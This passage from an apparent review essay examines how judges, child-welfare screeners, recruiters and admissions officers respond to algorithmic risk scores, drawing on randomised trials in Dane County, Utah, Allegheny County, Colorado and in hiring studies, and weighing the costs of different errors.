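The trial had no group of cases in which the PSA alone determined the decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues can still compare the PSA with the commissioner, because one can be more accurate than the other only in cases where their decisions would differ.

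In 195 of the 943 cases without a printout, the commissioner gave a signature bond although the PSA would have recommended cash bail, so the records show whether these defendants missed court. If, for example, 45 of them did, the commissioner would have been wrong in those 45 cases and the PSA in the other 150, a difference of 105 errors.

In another 89 cases, the commissioner demanded cash bail although the PSA would have given a signature bond, so nobody knows which decision was right. In these cases, the PSA makes 89 fewer errors than the commissioner if all the defendants would have come to court, and 89 more if none would have. Overall, the PSA makes between 16 and 194 more errors than the commissioner. The cases with a printout can narrow this range, because some similar defendants in those cases got signature bonds and their outcomes are known.

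In the real data, following the PSA alone would have led to needless cash bail much more often than the commissioner's decisions did, especially for non-white defendants. There was generally no clear difference in failed releases. When the outcome was violent crime, following the PSA alone would also have led to significantly more errors in total.

Angelova and colleagues found the opposite in the mid-Atlantic city, but they compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. The Dane County comparison uses the PSA's recommendations unchanged, which call for cash bail in about 36% of cases, whereas the commissioner demanded it in about 25%. A tool can rank defendants better than a judge and still make more errors if its cut-off is too strict. The result is therefore evidence against the county's rule as well as against the scores.

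The same method can evaluate any algorithm that researchers can run on the old cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues used Llama 3, an open language model, to make the judge's decision from the same facts as the PSA. Llama 3 also chose unnecessary cash bail more often than the commissioner did. This result is little evidence about newer models, or about how a model would perform if it were given the police account of the arrest.

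The researchers also looked for the best rule for when to show the PSA to a commissioner. The rule they found is to show it only when both scores are fairly high and the violence flag is present, which reduces the error rate for new crime by just one percentage point. A similar rule for when to follow the PSA guarantees an improvement of only 0.4 points.

### Which error costs favour the commissioner

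Counting errors treats a needless cash bail and a failed release as equally bad. Ben-Michael and colleagues also ask which ratios of D to R would make the commissioner the better choice.

In the invented example, the PSA does best if all 89 of the defendants with unknown outcomes would have come to court. It then makes 61 more needless demands for cash bail than the commissioner (150 − 89) but has 45 fewer failed releases. The commissioner is still better if

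61D > 45R,

which means that D/R is above about 0.74. Below that ratio, the answer depends on the missing outcomes. The PSA does worst if all 89 would have missed court, because it then makes 150 more needless demands and has 44 more failed releases. That is worse at any ratio, so no choice of error costs makes the PSA certain to be better.

The real results follow the same pattern. For missed hearings, the commissioner was clearly better than the PSA when a needless cash bail was treated as at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed hearing. For violent crime, the ratio had to be at least 0.35. At lower ratios the comparison was inconclusive, and the PSA was not clearly better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. The paper's introduction also reports that the PSA made significantly more total errors for missed hearings, but that is hard to reconcile with the 1.63 threshold, because a count of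 total errors treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which is a ratio of 1.

These results favour the commissioner less than they may seem to. A ratio of 0.35 means a violent crime is about 2.9 times as bad as a needless cash bail. Many people would consider a violent crime much worse than that, and for them the data don't settle which is better, but the result does help people who care a lot about needless bail. Imai and colleagues similarly concluded that the PSA's recommendations may be too severe unless a new crime is much worse than a decision that may jail someone needlessly.

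The evaluator chooses D and R, and the analysis compares the results of two sets of decisions under that choice, so none of these ratios estimates what the commissioner cared about. Judges A and B from the opening example would both get 1.63 for missed hearings, although their own ratios differ.

Randomising a score could in principle help researchers separate a judge's error costs from the judge's beliefs. This requires an exclusion restriction that the score affects decisions only by changing what the judge believes. But the Dane County printout contained a recommendation as well as the scores, and the evidence from Kentucky suggests that a recommendation can make judges act as if their error costs had changed. A trial would have to randomise the scores and the recommendation separately to avoid this problem.

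### Utah judges with only a file

In Utah, judges in four counties made the first decision about release and bail without a hearing. They read the charges, a police officer's short sworn account of the arrest and any criminal history they chose to look up online. The trial randomised defendants, rather than individual arrests, to have the PSA included in their file, so anyone arrested again stayed in the same group. Because there was no hearing, defendants could not know whether the judge had seen the PSA. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests from these files.

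The table gives shares of all cases with or without the PSA.

| Decision | PSA recommends release | PSA recommends something stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Without PSA: release | 13.3% | 5.0% |
| Without PSA: cash bail | 52.7% | 29.0% |
| With PSA: release | 18.0% | 5.6% |
| With PSA: cash bail | 46.1% | 30.3% |

Imai and colleagues write that 52.7% and 46.1% of cases got cash bail "even when the PSA recommended" release. The counts indicate that these are shares of all cases in each group, though the wording suggests shares of the release recommendations. The 13.3% in the first row is 671 cases, which implies a total of about 5,045, or roughly half of the whole sample. If the percentages are shares of all cases, the PSA recommended release for 66% of one group and 64% of the other. If they were shares of the release recommendations, those rates would be 28% and 33%, a difference that is very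 unlikely between such large randomised groups.

Among defendants for whom the PSA recommended release, judges demanded cash bail from about 80% when they did not have the PSA (52.7/66.0) and 72% when they did (46.1/64.1). Utah judges overrode far more recommendations than the Dane County commissioner, but they responded to the tool about as much. Their agreement with its recommendations rose by six points, from 42% to 48%.

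Nothing said in a courtroom can explain these overrides, but judges may have relied on information in the police account, which the PSA doesn't use. Rearrest rates weakly suggest that this information helped them identify riskier defendants. When judges decided without seeing the PSA, police rearrested 9.8% of the defendants whom the judge released and the PSA recommended releasing, and 14.0% of those who got cash bail despite a release recommendation, even though some of the second group spent time in jail, where they couldn't be rearrested. But cash bail can also increase crime, for example if someone loses a job while in jail, so the difference doesn't prove that the judges chose well.

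The published counts also allow a rough calculation of whether the PSA improved decisions, using the same method as in Dane County.

| Per 100 cases | Without PSA | With PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail | 18.3 | 23.6 |
| Released and rearrested | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Released and not rearrested | 16.1 | 20.6 |

With the PSA, judges made about 4.5 fewer needless demands for cash bail per 100 cases, but about 0.8 more releases that ended in rearrest. Ignoring chance variation, this is an improvement unless a rearrest is more than about five times as bad as a needless demand for cash bail. It is an improvement at the ratios of both Judge A (2:3) and Judge B (1:3).

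The gain seems to come from leniency rather than from better predictions. About 16% of the additional releases ended in rearrest, compared with 12% of the releases that judges made without the PSA. Judges who demanded cash bail from more than 80% of defendants had plenty of room to be more lenient, and telling them to release more people might have worked as well.

### From risk scores to triage scores

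A risk score predicts what a defendant would do if released, but not whether cash bail would change that behaviour. Imai and colleagues distinguish four kinds of defendant.

| | Rearrested if released? | Rearrested with cash bail? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | no | no |
| Preventable | yes | no |
| Hopeless | yes | yes |
| Backlash | no | yes |

A triage score gives the probability that a defendant belongs to each of these groups. Suppose two defendants both have a 40% risk of rearrest if released, and neither has any chance of being in the backlash group. The first has a 35% chance of being in the preventable group and a 5% chance of being in the hopeless group. For the second, these probabilities are reversed.

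If a rearrest counts as a loss of 1 and cash bail as a loss of 0.2, releasing either defendant has an expected loss of 0.40. With cash bail, the expected loss is 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25 for the first defendant and 0.2 + 0.35 = 0.55 for the second, so only the first should get it. A decision based on the risk score alone treats the two alike. This matters a great deal if bail changes the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants, as Danser and colleagues estimate for Dane County.

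Imai and colleagues use the idea to evaluate decisions, not to build a working triage score. They also allow a counterfactual loss, which depends on what would have happened under other decisions and so can include regret about the option not taken. If a judge demands cash bail from a safe defendant and from a preventable one, neither is rearrested. But the judge might regret demanding it from the safe defendant, who would not have been rearrested after release either.

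Nobody can observe the same defendant both released and on cash bail, so some counterfactual losses cannot be measured. Koch and Imai (2026) work out which ones in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*. They assume that among defendants with the same recorded characteristics, the decision is unrelated to how each would behave, and that every option has some chance of being chosen. Under these assumptions, data might show that 40 of every 100 defendants would be rearrested if released and 30 if given cash bail, but not how many would be rearrested either way.

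| Per 100 defendants | Possibility 1 | Possibility 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 60 | 30 |
| Preventable | 10 | 40 |
| Hopeless | 30 | 0 |
| Backlash | 0 | 30 |

Suppose a court counts an extra harm whenever it demands cash bail from someone who would have behaved well if released. There are 60 such people in both columns (safe plus backlash), so the court can calculate this harm. Suppose instead that it counts an extra harm for releasing someone whose crime cash bail would have prevented. There could be 10 such people or 40, and no amount of data of this kind could show which.

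Koch and Imai prove more generally that researchers can compare any two decision rules if and only if the loss is additive, meaning that it is a sum of terms that each depend on the outcome under a single option. The loss may also include a term that depends on several outcomes if that term is the same for every decision, because it then cancels out of the comparison.

With only two options, an additive counterfactual loss always ranks decision rules the same way as some ordinary loss, though including regret changes how the losses are interpreted. For example, adding 0.1 of regret when the rejected option would have gone well has the same effect on the ranking as subtracting 0.1 from the loss when the chosen option goes well.

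With three options, regret can change how the options rank. Suppose a judge can release, supervise or detain, and detention always prevents crime. Two defendants each have a 50% risk of crime if released. Supervision would certainly stop the first from offending but would not change the second's risk. An ordinary loss must rank release and detention the same way for both defendants, because their outcomes under those two options are the same. If the loss is 1 for a crime and 0.4 for detention, release has an expected loss of 0.5, so detention is better for both. But if detaining someone who would have behaved under supervision adds a regret of 0.2, the loss from detaining the first defendant rises to 0.6, and release becomes better than detention in that case.

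In Utah, Imai and colleagues considered two options, release and cash bail. Randomisation alone lets them compare judges with and without the PSA, since the data include each group's decisions and what followed. To evaluate a new rule, they must also assume that the files contain everything that affected both the judge's decision and the defendant's later behaviour. This assumption would be hard to defend in Dane County, where lawyers spoke at the hearing, but is plausible in Utah. The researchers used a language model to convert the police accounts into numbers, so that they could compare defendants with similar arrests as well as similar records.

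They then varied the cost of cash bail, the cost of misconduct after cash bail and the amount of regret. As expected, a higher cost of cash bail made decisions with the PSA look better, because judges who saw it were more lenient. The best rule for assigning bail also changed. A risk score in effect ignores misconduct by defendants who got cash bail. In one set of results, with a small amount of regret, the best rule assigned cash bail to substantially fewer people once the hearings those defendants missed were counted.

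## Child welfare screeners and risk scores

Anyone who suspects a child is being neglected can call a child protection hotline. Workers then decide whether to send an investigator to the family. They can err by leaving a child in danger or by putting a family through a needless investigation. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, call needless investigations burdensome and often stigmatising. But they would expect agencies to investigate too much, because a missed case can end in a child's death and bad publicity for the agency.

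### How the Allegheny score enters the decision

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced a risk score for screening decisions in August 2016. State law requires the county to investigate reports of abuse, so hotline workers can choose whether to investigate only when a report is of another kind, mostly neglect. Such reports made up 79% of all reports in 2017, according to the county Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019).

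A worker considers the caller's account, the children's ages and the county's records on everyone in the household, including earlier reports, arrests and foster care. The records contain hundreds of items, and before 2016 workers had little guidance on how to use them. The tool condenses them into a score from 1 to 20. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes the score as a prediction of whether a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. The original version also predicted whether someone would report the child again, and displayed the highest score that any child in the case received on either prediction.

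If any child's removal score was 18 or more, the original tool labelled the call a "mandatory" investigation. The label was only a strong recommendation, because workers could decide not to investigate if a supervisor approved.

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied 11,802 calls from the 19 months before the county adopted the tool and the 17 months after. They left out calls without a score, calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation. Workers investigated about 45% of the remaining calls in both periods, but they chose different families. The share they investigated rose from 58% to 71% among calls that a correctly calculated score would label mandatory, and fell among calls with low and moderate scores. Workers responded to the tool, but they overrode about a third of the mandatory labels they saw.

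The overall rate probably stayed the same because the county investigates as many cases as its staff can handle. This makes it hard to infer how much weight workers give to each kind of error. A worker with unlimited staff would follow the threshold rule and investigate whenever the perceived risk was above N/(N + M), where M is the weight given to a missed case and N the weight given to a needless investigation.

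Suppose instead that the county can investigate only 45 of every 100 calls, and that the least risky of those 45 has a perceived risk of 0.20. The workers' threshold can't be above 0.20, so they must consider a missed case at least four times as bad as a needless investigation. But they might have wanted to investigate every call with a risk above 0.05, which would mean they consider a missed case 19 times as bad. Their choices therefore show only that M/N is at least 4.

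### Wrong scores on the screen

Some of the scores workers saw were wrong because a technical fault made database queries return zeros for parts of a family's history. Workers could still look up the correct records themselves. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and found that most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

Because the fault made some displayed scores wrong, researchers can use it to tell whether workers obey the score or judge independently, which they can't do with an agreement rate. The table shows how often two hypothetical workers would investigate when the displayed score is sometimes wrong.

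| Displayed score | Correct score | Worker who obeys the screen | Worker who relies on the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 30% | 30% |
| 12 | 19 | 30% | 70% |
| 19 | 19 | 70% | 70% |
| 19 | 12 | 70% | 30% |

The two workers behave identically whenever the score is correct, and differ only when it is wrong.

When the displayed score was too low, the real workers behaved more like the worker who relies on the records. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher than the displayed one, but only about 30% of the others. The extra investigations were often worthwhile, as investigators offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other families investigated in that range. Overall, the workers' decisions tracked the correct score better than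 the displayed one.

Workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the calls that the tool had wrongly labelled mandatory, compared with 66% of all calls with the label, so they caught some of these errors. But at lower displayed scores, they investigated calls with inflated scores about as often as calls with correct ones.

This asymmetry might arise because a worker who dreads missing a case has more reason to double-check a low score than a high one. But it may also be easier to notice a history of neglect that doesn't seem to be reflected in the score than to notice that a high score is unsupported. The size of the errors could matter too. The fault replaced facts with zeros, which probably produced more large underestimates than large overestimates, and the comparison doesn't separate large errors from small ones.

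The recalculated scores are also imperfect because some records had changed since the call, for example when the county had identified a different perpetrator. If an investigation uncovered such facts, it could have raised the "correct" scores of the families that workers had chosen to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered less than the fault, but the changes could make the workers look more perceptive than they were.

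Among calls that should have been labelled mandatory, workers investigated about the same share whatever score they saw. Yet investigations of these calls rose a lot when the tool arrived, which is hard to explain if the displayed score made no difference. Perhaps having a score prompted workers to read the records more carefully, or there were too few badly wrong scores to reveal a difference.

The study is good evidence that experienced workers can catch a computer's mistakes, but weaker evidence that they have valuable private information, because the fault hid facts that the algorithm normally uses. The study also can't show whether overriding a correct score helps. These workers had learned to read the records before the tool existed, so newer staff might rely on the tool more.

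### Overrides and racial disparities

Research in Allegheny County suggests that both workers and the risk tool reduced racial disparities. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone, and found that the workers reduced the disparity between Black and white children. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) compared decisions before and after the tool was introduced, and found that the tool reduced the disparity. These findings can both be right if workers and the tool together produce a smaller gap than either would alone.

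In a summary of the first study, GroupLens (2022) quotes a worker who checked parents' criminal records only for signs of drug abuse. The worker said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". The worker may be sensibly correcting a tool that gives old records too much weight. But if old convictions do help to predict danger, the worker has a mistaken belief that happens to narrow the racial gap. Researchers can't tell which is true from the size of the gap.

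Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 79,725 reports, mostly of neglect, from 2010 to 2019. Before workers had the tool, they were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. Among reports with similar scores and circumstances, the gap was 6.4 points, and the tool reduced it by 3.1 points. The reduction was largest for reports with the highest scores, where investigation was usually the default.

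The evidence is weaker than evidence from a trial, because other changes in those years could have affected Black and white families differently. The overall gap later widened again, although it stayed smaller for high-scoring reports. Two of the three researchers disclose that they helped build the tool.

They also counted both kinds of error. A missed case is a report that workers did not investigate but that was followed by the child's removal within six months. A needless investigation is one that was not followed by a removal within six months.

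| Per 1,000 reports | Before the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cases, white children | 15.0 | 11.7 |
| Missed cases, Black children | 30.2 | 27.0 |
| Needless investigations, white children | 370 | 356 |
| Needless investigations, Black children | 428 | 412 |

Missed cases and needless investigations both became less common for both groups, which is an improvement for any ratio of M to N. The ratio matters only if it varies with risk. Among the highest-scoring reports, workers missed fewer cases but made more needless investigations, so someone who thought needless investigations were especially harmful to these families might object. Rittenhouse and colleagues consider this harm unlikely to outweigh the benefits.

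Removal from the home is a rough measure of both needless investigations and missed cases. An investigation counts as needless even if it made the home safe enough for the child to stay, and a neglected child doesn't count as missed if nobody reports the child again.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

Hospital records avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on the child protection agency's decisions. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) uses them in a randomised trial in a large Colorado county. In the paper's latest version (February 2026), the trial covers 4,681 children reported between November 2020 and March 2022.

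In this county, teams of about five social workers discuss each report and decide together. The trial randomised households so that teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for only some families. A family kept the same status if someone reported it again. The score predicted removal from home using only past records, not the new report. It came without a recommendation, so the trial avoids the difficulty in Kentucky and Dane County of separating the effect of a prediction from the effect of advice. Teams didn't have to look at the score, but they mentioned it in their notes in at least 73% of cases where it was available.

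Teams investigated about 30% of children both when they had the score and when they didn't. But children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, or about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17 (p = 0.068). An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was also 0.05 standard deviations lower in that group (p = 0.046). The researchers chose how to combine the six after registering their plan for the trial, though other methods gave broadly similar results. The evidence is encouraging, but a second trial could easily find a smaller effect.

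The teams did not achieve this by following the score, since they were about as likely to investigate low-scoring children as high-scoring ones, with or without the tool. An earlier draft reported that the tool made teams slightly less likely to investigate high-scoring children. Grimon and Mills now attribute that result to 544 children whose cases went to overflow meetings where nobody consulted the tool.

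To test whether scores helped teams choose better, the researchers compared harm among the children not investigated in each group. Randomisation had made the two groups equally at risk before the decision, and these children had no investigation that could have changed their outcomes. Less harm in the group with scores would therefore mean that teams had been better at recognising who was safe. The harm index for these children was 0.06 standard deviations lower in the group with scores, although this result is significant only at the 10% level. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited in the group with scores, compared with 6% in the other group.

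The most likely explanation for these better choices is that the score summarised the family's history, leaving the team more time to think about the new report. When teams had the score, their discussion notes were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and also more likely to distinguish past events from current ones. The benefits were concentrated in complex cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. Teams may also have considered whether an investigation would help, which the score doesn't measure because it only predicts removal. Many high-scoring families had already been investigated recently.

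The trial provides less evidence about race, because only 170 of the children were Black. Teams with the score seemed to investigate fewer low-scoring Black children, but the estimates are imprecise. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly statistically significant reduction in disparities in harm between demographic groups. The researchers traced this result to a software error, and the corrected reduction is not statistically significant.

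Grimon and Mills also conclude that workers with the tool would outperform the tool alone. They simulated investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores, using assumptions that favoured the algorithm. Workers with the tool were still slightly better at preventing harm under realistic assumptions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Other agencies have had different results. Haim and Vaithianathan studied a large county in the western United States where teams could see a score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. The score had only small effects, mainly on low-risk reports, that faded over time. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial in Northampton County with supervisors who decide which cases need closer scrutiny. The score led to more foster care and services for the children at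 highest predicted risk, and to fewer later reports of maltreatment.

None of these trials measures how workers weigh the two errors. Grimon and Mills offer a model of their result, but it assumes an answer to that question. A worker sees a noisy signal m of a child's risk and combines it with the average risk α:

estimated risk = (1 − γ)α + γm,

where γ is the reliability of the signal, from 0 to 1. Suppose the average risk is 10 on some scale, and a child's true risk and signal are both 18. If γ is 0.5, the worker estimates 14, which is 4 too low. If the tool raises γ to 0.75, the estimate is 16, which is only 2 too low. In the model, harm to the child is the square of any underestimate, so it falls from 16 to 4. Overestimates do the child no harm.

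The workers in the model try as hard to avoid overestimating risk as underestimating it, because needless investigations use up staff time and risk lawsuits. But real workers may care far more about missing a child in danger. If the number of investigations is fixed, better information would lead workers to choose the riskiest families whether they considered a missed case twice as bad as a needless investigation or fifty times as bad, so the trial's results would look much the same.

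## Recruiters and admissions officers

A recruiter with 20 jobs to fill, like a child welfare office that can investigate only a fixed number of families, mainly has to rank people. Firms also face the selective labels problem.

### A job test in 15 firms

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call centre work. The test asked about computer skills, personality, reasoning and how applicants would handle situations at work. An algorithm graded each applicant green (48%), yellow (32%) or red (20%), based on how earlier workers had answered and later performed. The firms encouraged recruiters to use the grades but let them hire the people they preferred.

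Carrier Management, a trade publication, reported in 2015 that the study covered more than 300,000 hires, but the revised paper covers 265,648. Of these workers, 91,319 were hired after the test was introduced, and 445 recruiters handled their applications.

The researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. Turnover was expensive because workers received several weeks of paid training, and half of those who left did so within about 99 days. Among those who left after the test arrived, workers graded green had stayed for an average of 122 days, those graded yellow for 110 and those graded red for 92. The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, which let the researchers compare hires with and without it. The test lengthened tenure by about 25%, so the grades contained useful information.

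An exception occurs when a recruiter hires a lower-graded applicant while a higher-graded one in the same pool goes unhired. The researchers count every such pair and divide by the largest number of pairs that the pool would allow:

exception rate = [Y × g + R × (g + y)] / maximum,

where Y and R are the numbers of yellows and reds hired, and g and y are the numbers of greens and yellows left unhired.

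Suppose a recruiter must hire four people from five greens, three yellows and two reds. The worst choice by the test's standard is both reds and two yellows, which produces 22 pairs.

| Hired | Pairs | Exception rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 greens | 0 | 0% |
| 3 greens, 1 yellow | 2 | 9% |
| 2 greens, 1 yellow, 1 red | 8 | 36% |

The average exception rate in the real pools was 22%, and some recruiters consistently made more exceptions than others. Recruiters whose rate was one standard deviation (roughly ten percentage points) above the average hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time than those hired by average recruiters at the same location. The test also lengthened tenure less where exceptions were common, by about 10% at a location with an exception rate one standard deviation above the average, compared with about 26% at a location with an average rate.

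### What frequent exceptions reveal

In the researchers' model, a recruiter values a hire at

(1 − k)a + kb,

where a is the worker's value to the firm, b is anything else that attracts the recruiter, and k is the weight on b. Recruiters make more exceptions if they have better private information about a, and also if k is higher. Better information leads to better hires, while a higher k leads to worse ones. If recruiters made exceptions only because they knew more, those who made the most should have had the best hires. They had the worst, so Hoffman and colleagues infer that many exceptions came from bias or mistakes.

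In the model, b can represent either a preference, such as a liking for applicants who share the recruiter's hobbies, or a false belief, such as misplaced confidence in an impression from an interview. Like Becker's outcome test, the study therefore can't separate the two.

The result also doesn't mean that the typical exception is a mistake. Suppose two recruiters each hire 100 people, and hires who follow the test stay 120 days on average. The first recruiter makes ten well-informed exceptions, each adding 30 days to the hire's stay. The second makes ten equally good ones and another 20 on a hunch, each of those 20 shortening the stay by 30 days.

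| | Exceptions | Average tenure |
|---|---|---|
| First recruiter | 10 | 123 days |
| Second recruiter | 30 | 117 days |

The recruiter who makes more exceptions does worse, as in the study, but banning exceptions would also make the first recruiter's hires worse. The exception rate is also a poor measure of skill in some settings, since good and bad judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode their algorithm about equally often.

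The inference could fail if recruiters care about something other than tenure, since they might knowingly hire people who will leave sooner but work faster. Hoffman and colleagues checked this in six firms that recorded output per hour, and found no sign that recruiters who made more exceptions hired more productive people. The data cover only about a quarter of hires, but the estimates are precise enough to rule out all but a very small gain in productivity.

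Recruiters may instead have been responding to their own targets. A manager at the company that sold the test told the researchers that recruiters always have targets for filling posts, such as 20 new hires by March 1, and often have targets for short-term retention. A recruiter who is short of hires in late February has a good reason to take a yellow applicant who can start at once. The firm may then get a worse worker even though the recruiter judged the applicant correctly. This is a form of omitted payoff bias, and measuring output per hour would not reveal it.

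The data also do not record job offers. If every green applicant turns the job down and the recruiter then hires a yellow applicant, the hire looks like an exception even though the recruiter did not choose to make one. The result held in pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this is less likely, though green applicants in those pools could still have turned down offers.

Finally, some recruiters may have had unusually weak green applicants. The researchers therefore looked at higher-graded applicants whom a recruiter passed over and the firm hired in a later month. These greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Carrier Management had reported 8%, based on the first draft. The evidence against hiring reds is stronger, because the greens and yellows passed over for them stayed about 14% and 12%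 longer. But these comparisons leave out everyone the firm never hired, and applicants were not randomly assigned to recruiters.

The evidence best supports the modest conclusion that recruiters who often overrode this test would have done better to override it less. The abstract of the journal version, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), is also cautiously worded, referring to managers who "appear to hire against test recommendations". In *The Hiring Revolution*, a 2026 interview with the economics consultancy Analysis Group, Hoffman said that the pattern varied across managers and that overrides may reflect differences in the quality of their judgment. He thought firms should "actively guide human judgment alongside these tools" and keep checking how the tools perform. According to the original paper, its results may not apply to skilled jobs or teamwork, where a recruiter's impressions could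 be worth more.

### Better and worse algorithms

A recruiter may also follow an algorithm to save effort. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, argues that a better algorithm can therefore lead to worse decisions. Suppose a recruiter finds checking an application carefully as unpleasant as a 20% chance of getting it wrong. The recruiter will check if the algorithm is right 75% of the time, because accepting its advice would carry a 25% chance of error, but will accept the advice if the algorithm is right 85% of the time. If careful checking always gives the right answer, as in Dell'Acqua's model, the recruiter will make no mistakes with the worse algorithm and be wrong 15% of the time with the better one.

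To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters from an online freelancing platform, at an average of about $40 an hour, and asked each to assess 44 applications for a software job on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths. Dell'Acqua therefore avoided the selective labels problem, because he had test results for every applicant, including those the recruiters rejected.

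Recruiters received either no advice or advice from an algorithm that was right almost always, about 85% of the time, or about 75% of the time. They knew how accurate their algorithm was and first practiced on eight applications with feedback. More accurate recruiters earned a larger bonus, up to $20. The table shows estimates for the final 32 applications, adjusted for recruiters' characteristics and excluding the 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

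| Algorithm's accuracy | Advice followed | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | – | 72% | 20 seconds |
| About 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters spent much longer on each application when they had the 75% algorithm, which fits the theory. But they didn't click on significantly more of the applicant's information, and the evidence that they made better decisions is weak. Accuracy in the 75% and 85% groups differed by only one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The difference was clearer on a ten-point scale that also gave credit for justified confidence (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments).

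The figures also suggest that recruiters relied too little on the 85% algorithm, rather than too much. If they had followed it every time, they would have been right in 85% of cases instead of 74%. The numbers in the table imply that they overrode it in about 26 of every 100 cases, and that around 18 of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The recruiters may still have paid too little attention. The model doesn't account for the benefit of trusting the algorithm more because it assumes that careful people are always right, whereas recruiters without an algorithm were wrong in 28% of cases.

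The 53% figure is also odd. If recruiters' errors were unrelated to the algorithm's, people who were right 72% of the time would agree with a 75% accurate algorithm in about 61% of cases without seeing its predictions. Either the recruiters tended to go against its advice, or their errors and the algorithm's tended to fall on different applicants, or the study counted only some agreements as "following".

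Experienced recruiters seemed to rely more on their own judgment. The 75% algorithm raised their accuracy by 3 points, compared with almost nothing for less experienced recruiters, but the near-perfect algorithm raised it by only 11 points, compared with 17 for the others. These estimates are imprecise, but the pattern makes sense, because relying on one's own judgment helps when the advice is poor but reduces accuracy when it is good.

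Dell'Acqua's experiment provides evidence about recruiters' effort and confidence, but it doesn't show how they weigh interviewing a weak candidate against missing a strong one. The bonus treated the two mistakes alike, so Dell'Acqua had in effect set their relative weight for the recruiters.

### What the 90% figure measures

In a 2025 experiment from the University of Washington, the algorithm's advice was biased by race. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues gave online participants four minutes to choose three of five candidates for a job. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. These four were about equally qualified. The algorithm never recommended the fifth, who was plainly unqualified.

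Each participant made four such choices, for either high-status jobs, such as construction manager, or low-status ones, such as housekeeper. They chose first without advice, then with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased advice in random order. The neutral advice recommended one candidate from each group. The severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The moderately biased advice favoured one group about three-quarters of the time, a rate based on the bias of real language models. The analysis covers 528 people and 1,526 choices.

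| Advice | Chose mostly white candidates, high-status jobs | Chose mostly white candidates, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favours white | 75% | 70% |
| Severely favours white | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favours non-white | 25% | 23% |
| Severely favours non-white | 9% | 14% |

The paper's abstract reports that people favoured the algorithm's preferred group "up to 90% of the time", a figure that others tend to repeat. That is correct for severe bias in high-status jobs, but the rate was about 85% for severe bias in low-status jobs and between 70% and 77% for moderate bias. Three of the eight comparisons between moderately biased advice and no advice or neutral advice were not statistically significant.

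The figure also sounds more extreme than it is. Anyone who chose three of the four qualified candidates had to take two from one group and one from the other, so "favouring" white candidates means choosing two of them instead of one. If 90% of participants do this, white candidates get 63% of the places, compared with 50% if the choices are balanced. Each non-white candidate's chance of selection falls from 75% to 55%, which is still a serious disadvantage for someone just as well qualified.

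The researchers' filter for careless answers could have raised the figure. They dropped the 15% of choices that included the unqualified candidate. Someone who picks three of the five candidates at random will include that candidate 60% of the time, while someone who accepts the two recommendations without reading anything and picks only the third person at random will do so a third of the time. Careless people who followed the advice were therefore more likely to stay in the data than careless people who ignored it.

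### Two scores for the same applicant

In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested whether a score influenced real decisions at a selective American university. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, based on its predicted chance of admission. The university used the scores to help officers allocate their attention, and never admitted or rejected anyone because of a score alone.

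The researchers built two models in the same way, one from a single year of past decisions and the other from two years, because it would have been unethical to give some applicants a deliberately bad score. The models were about equally accurate overall, but gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants, with an average gap of about 1.5 points across all applicants. The officers saw a score from one of the models, chosen at random, and didn't know which. Every officer saw a score and only its value varied, whereas the court trials in Wisconsin and Utah randomised whether a judge saw one at all.

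Applicants with higher displayed scores were much more likely to get in, which someone reading ordinary records could mistake for officers following the scores. When the models disagreed, officers admitted about 4.4% of applicants if they saw the higher score and 4.0% if they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be chance (p = 0.21). It didn't grow consistently with the size of the disagreement, and there was no sign of an effect among applicants whom at least one model scored 9 or 10. Most of the agreement between scores and decisions therefore arose because officers valued qualities in the files similar to those that raised the models' scores.

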